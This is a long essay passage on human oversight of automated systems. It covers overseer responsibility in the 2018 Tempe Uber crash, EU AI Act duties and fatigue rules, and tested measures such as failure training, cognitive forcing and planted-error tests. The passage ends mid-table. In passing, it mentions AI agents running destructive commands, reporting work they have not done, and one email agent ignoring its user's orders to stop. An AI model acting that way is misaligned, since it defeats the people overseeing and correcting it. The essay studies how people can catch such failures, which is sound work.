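Suppose the employee gets drunk at lunch and is too drunk at three o'clock to press the stop button. The definition seems to excuse them because they lacked self-control at three, but almost nobody would accept that excuse. Aristotle mentioned laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober.

The usual reply is that responsibility can be traced back to an earlier moment. Fischer and Ravizza, whose idea of guidance control Sterz and colleagues borrow, accept that someone who freely puts themselves into a state in which they can't respond to reasons may be responsible for what they then do. The definition can allow for this because it applies to any decision, including the decision to drink at lunch. The employee had the power to stay sober, knew what whisky does and could have refused it.

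Courts reason in a similar way. Emil Decina, a driver in Buffalo, knew he was prone to epileptic seizures. In 1955 he had one at the wheel and killed four children. New York's highest court ruled the following year that he could stand trial even though he couldn't control the car during the seizure, because he had chosen to drive alone despite knowing the risk.

Tracing works only if the person controlled the earlier choice, could have foreseen where it would lead, and had a reasonable alternative. Two overseers who fail to act in the same way can therefore differ in whether tracing applies to them.

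| Why the overseer didn't act | Earlier choice | Could they foresee the result? | Did they have a reasonable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk | Drinking before the shift | Yes | Yes |
| Watching a phone | Taking the phone out | Yes | Yes |
| Exhausted by a compulsory double shift | Staying at work | Partly, since tired people underestimate how impaired they are | Perhaps only risking their job |
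| Mind wandered during dull work | None, except taking the job | Often not | Not in the job as designed |

In the last two cases, tracing leads mainly to the employer, who chose the length of the shift and designed the job. Even where an employee did make an earlier choice, it may have been too innocent to justify blaming them. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that people often couldn't reasonably have foreseen the results of their earlier choices, so tracing justifies less blame than philosophers tend to assume.

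### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually detailed record of an overseer who didn't act in time.

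A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What Vasquez did |
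|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Had not yet taken over |
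| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

The car's software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine which way she was moving. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although test drivers encountered them routinely.

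Uber had introduced the one-second suppression to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. During that second, the system checked whether the danger was real. The driver also had a chance to take over, but the car did not warn them that the second had begun. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

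The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it drove the car. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her path and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test with a dummy, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

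The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car was 243 feet from the point of impact when the road straightened, and the board calculated that a driver who started braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. That limit seems slightly cautious, because the car needed only about 70 feet to stop under such hard braking, so the driver could have started braking as late as 2.6 seconds after the road straightened.

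If Vasquez had been watching, she probably could have saved Herzberg, or at least made the impact less severe. She might still not have stopped in time, because even 2.6 seconds is slightly less than the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data. But braking late would have given Herzberg longer to get clear, which is how Volvo's system avoided her in the simulations.

### How Uber supervised its drivers

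Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver after introducing a tablet that made recording simpler. This let Uber run more cars, but it also removed a colleague who could also watch the road and would have noticed if the driver was watching a television show.

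Uber banned drivers from using phones and had cameras that could show whether they obeyed, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When they did check, usually after someone reported a problem, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

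The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

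The NTSB doesn't assign fault, so this ranking isn't a verdict on who was to blame. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. The findings themselves support different views of who was responsible. The board calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which suggests that Uber should have expected it of any driver, but it also describes one of her long looks as deliberate.

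Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. They accused her of negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary from the *Arizona State Law Journal*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family.

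### Was the driver responsible?

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In the last second, Vasquez lacked epistemic access, because she knew too little to act, and almost all causal power, because she looked up too late to do anything useful. Judged only on that second, she would be excused under Sterz and colleagues' definition.

Tracing leads to a different answer, because she seems to have chosen the distraction before the dull part of the trip began, not after trying to concentrate and getting bored. Records from the streaming service show that her account began playing a television show at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car entered a public road. She knew the rule against phones, could foresee that looking down would keep her from seeing the road, and could have left the phone in her bag.

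Her lawyers said instead that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records show that she wasn't. If the lawyers were right, she was still looking away from the road, but for her job, which would give her employer a larger part in the distraction.

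On either account, she probably had self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, at least when she decided where to put her phone and whether to look at it. Either she did not use that self-control or her intentions were at fault. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, and she had been on driving duty for about 45 minutes after a night with seven hours available for sleep.

None of this reduces Uber's responsibility. Uber could have kept a second person in the car or checked the recordings. It had caught other drivers using phones, so it knew that its ban didn't always work. Holding Vasquez more responsible doesn't require holding Uber less responsible. If either an attentive driver or working emergency brakes would have prevented the death, then it happened only because both were missing, and Vasquez and Uber can each be fully responsible for their own failure.

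Vasquez's defence lawyer told the court that with only one person in the car, such a crash was a matter of time. This is a good argument that Uber was responsible, but a weaker one for excusing Vasquez. A company can predict that some of its drivers will watch their phones, but that doesn't show that any particular driver couldn't help it.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 paper that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame when a system fails, although they had little control over it. She called them a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

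One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators didn't realise that a valve was stuck open. A light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received an order to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts blamed the operators, who did make mistakes, but their equipment had misled them.

Some evidence suggests that the public assigns blame in this way. Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

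Elish's idea is that the person had little control but received most of the blame. The second part fits the Tempe case fairly well, since Vasquez was the only one to face criminal charges. But Uber also lost permission to test in Arizona, and the NTSB criticised its safety culture at length.

The claim about control fits only the final moments. When the car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it relied on a driver who had received no warning and had almost no time to act. Even a driver who had looked away for a legitimate reason would have struggled to react, and blaming that driver would have been a clear case of a moral crumple zone. Blaming Vasquez isn't such a clear case, because she had been able to watch the road for the previous half-hour. But a person can deserve blame and still receive too much of it compared with everyone else involved, and Elish's criticism of how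 people assign blame applies to that narrower point.

### Who feels responsible?

Designers can change how much control an overseer has, and with it how responsible the overseer feels. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people who watched videos of ten flights by a simulated delivery drone. Each time there was a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, a sound signalled that they had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

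A simulated AI assistant greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they were, from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and had less influence on the crash. The differences between having two, four and six actions were not significant. The number of choices didn't measurably change how much people blamed the AI's developer. The results for the AI itself are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its detailed results include a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

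People seem to have judged their own responsibility partly by whether they had any choice. Those in the single-action group were right that they had little, because they could reject the only action but doing so couldn't solve the problem. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was a pseudo-option, which would help explain why people rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The other groups' feelings of responsibility may have been less accurate. Nobody could have saved the drone in the tenth flight, whether they had one action or six, so nobody was responsible for that crash on Sterz and colleagues' definition. Yet having two useless actions apparently made people feel about as responsible as having six. Their ratings may also reflect crashes on earlier flights, which they could have prevented. Still, the result suggests that a company could make overseers accept blame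 by giving them choices that make no difference, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against this.

In this experiment, the AI's help improved decisions only when it left people a single action, and so no choice. People left with two or four actions weren't measurably more accurate than people left with all six. When the AI leaves only one action, it is unclear what the person contributes, and it would be unreasonable to hold them responsible for the result.

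The participants were recruited online, with no real drone at risk and no long, boring shift in which to lose concentration, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible also watch less carefully. It does show why interviews with overseers are weak evidence about responsibility, since how responsible overseers feel may not match whether they could have prevented the harm.

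### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts duties on the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organisations that deploy them, but it doesn't make individual overseers responsible when oversight fails. National laws on negligence may still apply to an overseer, as Arizona's criminal law applied to Vasquez.

Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable overseers to override or stop the system, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely automatically on its output, known as automation bias. Sterz and colleagues connect the awareness requirement with epistemic access and self-control. They also find it out of place, because the Act singles out this bias and omits other psychological influences, such as exhaustion and motivation.

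Being aware of the problem protects overseers only modestly. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments knew they had to supervise the car, and many still crashed. Someone who can explain automation bias well may still approve an agent's fiftieth request without reading it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Sterz and colleagues read this requirement as covering epistemic access and causal power. Training could also help overseers notice that their attention is slipping, and "support" could include a colleague to take over from a tired overseer. But the article doesn't mention fatigue, working hours, breaks, workload or monotony. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight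 measures.

An employer could therefore appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority to stop a system, make them watch it alone through a ten-hour night shift, and still appear to meet the wording of Article 26. A regulator could object that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but that article addresses how the provider designs the system. The regulator would instead have to argue that rest counts as "necessary support", or that the employer had ignored the provider's instructions.

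Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's Working Time Directive generally entitles employees to 11 hours of rest each day, a break if they work more than six hours, and an average week of no more than 48 hours, although some countries let employees agree to work longer. These limits are meant for workers in general and don't account for how quickly attention can decline when someone watches for rare signals, so six hours of uninterrupted monitoring could be legal.

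As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply. They were due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
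|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if they are old and unchanged |

The amendment also moves machinery, including factory robots, out of the full set of rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add many of the same requirements to the EU's machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). It must carry over Article 14, so the maker of a robot would still have to make human oversight possible. But it does not have to carry over Article 26, so the factory's duty to assign a competent, well-supported person would have to come from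 other laws, such as those on workplace safety.

### Rules about the overseer's condition

Aviation and nuclear power regulate the state of the person on duty much more directly. US rules for passenger airlines that took effect in 2014 limit how long pilots can fly and require them to rest beforehand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted fatigue rules in 2008 for plant staff such as control-room operators, maintenance workers and guards.

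| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | US airline pilots | US nuclear staff, 2008 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest before work | Not mentioned | 10 hours, with a chance to sleep for 8 | Normally 10 hours between shifts |
| Limit on work | Not mentioned | 8 or 9 hours of flying for a crew of two | 16 hours in any 24, and 72 in any seven days |
| Alcohol and drugs | Not mentioned | Random tests | Random tests |
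| Fatigue on the day | Not mentioned | Pilots must declare themselves fit before a flight | Staff can declare themselves unfit, and the employer must then assess them |

These rules divide responsibility between the worker and the employer. A pilot who is too tired must say so, and the airline must not let that pilot fly. If an exhausted pilot makes a mistake, investigators can check whether the airline's schedule broke the limits and whether the pilot made a false declaration. They don't have to rely only on judging how much self-control the pilot had in the few seconds before the mistake.

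Fixed limits on hours, unlike declarations of fitness, don't depend on tired people noticing their own impairment, though a limit of 16 hours in a day is not very strict. Similar rules would suit some AI overseers better than others. A company that runs a control room for robot taxis could easily schedule rest and relief staff, but it would be unreasonable to require a programmer to take a breath test before approving an agent's edits to a hobby project.

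Limits on working hours wouldn't have prevented the crash in Tempe. Uber already limited drivers to ten hours at the wheel, and Vasquez, the safety driver, was well within that limit. She had a regular job, enough time to sleep and a working steering wheel, but nobody was checking whether she watched the road.

In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Although no one had been hurt, the commission held both the company and its staff responsible for the operators' inattention. It later fined the company $1.25 million and fined individual operators as well.

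## Which measures help overseers follow through?

Employers can try several measures besides fining operators who slept on duty, since they can't learn from a fine how to keep the next shift awake. These measures act on different steps of an intervention. For example, rest makes an employee more likely to notice that a robot's arm has strayed, while practice with the stop button may help them press it sooner. Researchers have rarely tested these measures on people who oversee AI, so much of the evidence comes from other activities, such as screening baggage and eating vegetables.

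### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's experiment gives a rough idea of how much rest could help. His participants caught about 84% of the signals in the first half-hour and about 76% over the whole two hours. If a break every half-hour had restored them completely, they would have missed 16% instead of 24%. Rest could therefore prevent about a third of the misses, but not those that occur when people are fresh. It would help even less with people who do badly from the start, as Anthropic's testers did.

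European Union rules on aviation security say that a screener should normally look at a continuous flow of X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes, then do something else for at least ten, so an airport needs three people to staff two machines. It isn't clear that this limit improves detection much. In 2020 Daniela Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger had professional screeners work through simulated X-ray images for an hour, and found no clear drop in detection even without scheduled breaks. This may be because an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener decides.

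Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise signs of fatigue, but the paper reports no test of either measure. After a rotation, the new overseer doesn't know what the agent has been doing. If the agent is halfway through moving a database, changing overseers could do more harm than leaving a tired one in place for another ten minutes. Rotation makes most sense for people who watch a live system for brief signs of danger, with handovers between tasks.

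### Training that includes failures

Warning people that a system can fail seems to help much less than letting them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two with 23 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For about half of them, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

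The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of those who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to react before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during training. When the aid missed another fault later, the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to react). The first group had apparently learned from a real failure what the others had learned in training.

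This effect is large but narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Failure training had made students check for missing alarms but not for bad advice. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely when the aid was silent.

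About a fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had looked up all the information they needed to prove the aid wrong. They may have misread it, or noticed that it contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote two years later, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiment doesn't really contradict this, since it reduced one kind of error in a small group tested soon after training. It doesn't show whether the effect would last a month. AI agents are also harder to train for than a simple alarm, because they can misread an instruction, run a destructive command or report work they haven't done. An overseer who has practised catching one of these failures may still miss the others.

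### Monitoring the overseer's attention

An employer can use cameras to check whether an overseer is looking at the system and remind them when they look away. This might have helped in Tempe, because an automatic warning could have reached Rafaela Vasquez while she was still looking down.

Reminders to watch the road can't make drivers understand what they see. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, some drivers who got such reminders still crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. A gaze monitor therefore protects people mainly from long distractions.

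Software can measure how long an overseer takes to approve an agent's request. Someone who approves a 40-word request after one second almost certainly hasn't read it, and the software could ask them to look again. This would be easy to try, but people might learn to wait a little before clicking.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating how busy an overseer is from what is happening around them, without putting sensors on their body. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who handles weapons systems and reviews an AI system's security alerts. If many ships are nearby or the submarine is manoeuvring often, the software would hold back minor alerts, on the assumption that the sailor has little attention to spare.

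A submarine may be busiest when a cyberattack would do the most damage, so Conklin and colleagues keep a separate estimate of how exposed the submarine is to attack and let more alerts through when that estimate is high. They hypothesize that these signals predict how well people review alerts, but they haven't yet tested this.

### If-then plans

An overseer can also decide in advance exactly what will make them act. Psychologists call this an *implementation intention*, or if-then plan. An example is "If a command contains the word 'delete', then I will open the list of files before I answer." This is more specific than a goal such as "I will watch the agent carefully."

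According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026), an if-then plan needs a cue the person can perceive, a response they can carry out directly and a clear link between the two. The link is supposed to work like a habit, so that noticing the cue brings the response to mind without deliberation. The plan "If something looks suspicious, then I will be careful" doesn't meet the requirements for either the cue or the response.

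Early results were impressive. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68% of the time.

Later estimates are lower. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* summarises a 2024 analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, which put the overall effect at 0.36 and the effect on behaviour at 0.27. One correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced the overall effect to 0.15. At 0.27, a person with a plan does better than a person without one about 58% of the time, and at 0.15, about 54%.

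Two meta-analyses from 2026 don't settle the size of the effect. Melum and Martiny-Huenger pooled 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, counting only plans that met a strict definition. People with such plans reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than people whom researchers had only encouraged to eat more. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an effect size of 0.31, which fell to 0.18 when the researchers excluded small studies with unusually large effects, but rose to 0.52 when they excluded studies with a high risk of bias.

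Plans seem to help most when people already want to act. In a study of 114 women at an English medical practice, 92% of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended it, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were highly motivated from the start. A study of 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania in 2008 found a much smaller effect. Turnout was 43.8% among those assigned to get a call asking about their voting plans and 42.9% among those assigned to get no call. The gap was small partly because the callers never reached many of the people they were assigned to call.

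None of these people had to stop a machine within seconds. The closest evidence on oversight comes from the airline rule for unstable landings, which is also an if-then instruction: if the aircraft isn't stable at 500 feet, go around. When the rule applies, crews break it more than nine times out of ten. However, airlines wrote that rule and many pilots think it is too strict, whereas an if-then plan is supposed to serve a goal the person already has. Making an if-then plan takes almost no effort and probably helps a little, but an employer can't create one just by issuing a rule.

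### Deciding before the AI does

Reviewers who see an AI's answer first may never form their own view. *Cognitive forcing* means interrupting this shortcut as people decide, usually by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. One version required people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another required them to click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the researchers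 combined their results.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but hardly changed the overall share. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered the share of correct choices from roughly 72% to 67%. People became more willing to reject the AI's advice, including some of its good advice. That could still be worthwhile for an overseer if accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

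The people who liked and trusted the system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chose the most popular design might therefore choose one of the least safe.

Forcing physicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's did not help in a trial published in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, 18 of them in their final year of medical school, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer first. The other half listened and answered before seeing it, and could then change their answer. The physicians learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand. These were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings,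 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further hint that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six physicians mentioned unprompted afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. In the last block, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

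The results do not show that forcing makes physicians worse. The groups did not differ significantly overall. They changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks, but the spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap in the last block from about 2 points in favour of forcing to 27 points against it.

The trial is more informative about what happened after the physicians gave their first answers. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's help, the accuracy of first answers did not fall significantly from block to block. But from the second block onwards, the answers they gave with the AI's help were less accurate than their first answers, so some physicians must have reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Changing it back took no effort or courage, so this wasn't an inability to act. They had been given good reason to think the AI was more accurate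 than they were, and they apparently got no feedback to the contrary. Their confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers were about as accurate as before.

The results may differ because the AI's errors were easier to confirm in one experiment than in the other. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, anyone who looked properly at a photograph of a meal could see that the AI had overlooked the rice, so making people look could help. Schlicker and colleagues made people listen and commit to a judgement, but this gave a physician who heard a murmur no new reason to trust their own hearing over an AI that reported none and was supposedly 96% accurate. Other differences could also matter, since the meal study used explanations and untrained participants, and its AI didn't get steadily worse.

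When the AI was often wrong, people in both studies did better without it than they did using it with forcing. Forcing is worth trying where the overseer can verify an answer independently, but it doesn't eliminate the influence of a wrong recommendation.

### Making the job worth doing

Researchers have also tried to make oversight less dull, assuming that people stay attentive to work they find interesting and meaningful. In workshops reported by Faas and colleagues in 2025, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers graded by an AI, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for borderline cases or the kinds of answers that the AI graded badly. The researchers turned such findings into twelve design considerations, including giving overseers varied work, feedback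 and contact with colleagues.

Faas and colleagues tried some of these ideas in the later three-month study of eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations. After two months, the researchers added six features. Tutors most valued the filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They used the features for saving a conversation for later and messaging a student less. The tutors also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers once changed the assistant's instructions to reflect that feedback.

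Most tutors felt more competent afterwards but still doubted that their reviews made any difference. One wondered whether anyone would use the reviews to improve the assistant. An overseer who never sees an intervention change anything has less reason to make the next one, and a better interface won't fix that if the organisation actually ignores the feedback.

The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. An interface can show overseers where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide what counts as an error. Otherwise, an overseer may hesitate simply because they don't know whether there is anything to correct.

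The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and nobody measured how many errors they caught before and after the change. The study gives decent reasons to redesign the work, but it doesn't estimate how much safer the redesign would make it.

### Planting errors

An employer who wants to know whether overseers would act can plant errors and count how many they stop. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. When a screener marks one, the computer shows that it was a test. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests similar tests for anyone who relies on people to review AI, along with setting thresholds at which the machine must defer.

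The number of planted errors matters a great deal. Suppose an overseer catches only 90% of errors. The chance of catching *n* independent ones in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 29:

0.9²⁸ ≈ 5.2%, 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

An overseer who catches all 29 has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate above 90%. Catching ten out of ten is weaker evidence, because someone with a catch rate of 75% would do it in about one in 18 runs of ten.

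| Catch rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Planted errors needed with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The employer has to choose the number of errors and permitted misses before the test starts. Extending a test from 29 errors to 46 after someone misses one gives them a second chance to pass, which weakens the result. But many good overseers would fail a test that permits no misses. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only about a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row.

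Independent tests are hard to arrange. If an employer plants 29 similar errors in one afternoon, an overseer who catches the first will be looking for the rest. Giving one error each to 29 people avoids this, but then a perfect score shows only that the group's average catch rate is above 90%, and one of them could still miss most errors.

The planted errors have to be harmless, as in Anthropic's study, where no dangerous command could run. They also have to look like real errors. If every planted command deletes a folder called "test", overseers will learn to recognize the planted commands. If the employer pays overseers for each planted error they catch, they can earn more by blocking everything, so the employer also has to count the harmless actions they block.

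### Why real errors are easier to miss

An overseer who passes such a test may still do much worse on real errors, because real errors are rarer. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe inserted mammograms into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, at a rate low enough to keep cancers rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same mammograms in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

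Signal detection theory can explain a gap like this even if no one has become lazy. Suppose an overseer is good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3. Suppose also that allowing a harmful action is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and that the overseer blocks an action whenever doing so has the lower expected harm.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
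|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10, during a test | 94% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000, in normal work | 49% | 0.1% |

The overseer sees equally well and makes the best decision in both situations. But an employer who tested them for a week at the higher rate would expect 94% in normal work and get about half that.

One remedy is to keep testing overseers indefinitely. If planted errors keep appearing among real ones and overseers can't tell them apart, they should catch both at about the same rate. The planted errors also make overseers more careful, because errors are no longer so rare. Conklin and colleagues similarly propose sending people occasional cases that the AI could have handled alone, so that they stay in practice. The drawback is more false alarms. In the example, an overseer who stays as wary as during the test will block about 70 of every 1,000 harmless actions instead of one. This may be acceptable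 for payments that a bank can release an hour later, but not for a production line that takes a day to restart.

### Drills

Planted errors usually test whether someone will click a button on a screen, but a real intervention can be much harder to carry out. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Such a test covers the scanners, the search of the passenger and the staff's willingness to stop the queue, whereas inserting a picture into an X-ray image does not.

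A drill can do the same for AI. The employer sets up a realistic emergency and measures the time from the first sign of danger until the system has actually stopped. Summer Yue could have run a five-minute drill in which her email agent carried out a long, harmless task on a full inbox and she tried to stop it from her phone. The drill would probably have shown her, before anything was at stake, that the agent ignored her orders.

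Announced drills show whether people know how to stop the system and whether the controls work. They reveal little about whether anyone would notice a danger during normal work, which takes an unannounced drill to test. Both kinds must be repeated many times to establish a success rate. A team that holds one drill a month and never fails would need almost two and a half years to show a rate above 90%. But a single failed drill can reveal a broken button or a forgotten password.

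Practice may also make stopping less frightening, especially if managers accept false alarms without complaint. But practice in carrying out an intervention won't help much if the difficulty is deciding to intervene. Pilots who landed from an unstable approach were just as confident that they could go around as pilots who went around. A useful drill for them would have to recreate the moment when the runway is close, the aircraft is only slightly too fast, and landing still looks reasonable.

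## When should safety not depend on a person acting in the moment?

Training can't prepare people to act while they are asleep. Early on 9 November 2016, a tram driver in Croydon, south London, had almost nothing to do for about 49 seconds as his tram ran through a series of tunnels at around 80 km/h. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) that he probably lost awareness of the driving task, possibly because he fell asleep for a moment. He braked too late for a sharp curve with a 20 km/h limit. The tram entered it at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven people.

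The tram had a *dead man's handle*, a control that the driver had to keep pressing. If he let go, an alarm sounded, and the tram braked unless he pressed it again within four seconds. Investigators found the handle in working order, so the driver must have kept pressing it while unaware of what he was doing. The weight of an arm can be enough to keep it pressed. The tram had no system that would brake it for going too fast.

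Designers have several ways to reduce what a person has to do at the critical moment. These cover different steps, from noticing a danger to completing an intervention, and all of them sometimes stop or delay something harmless.

| Design | What the person no longer has to do in the moment | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
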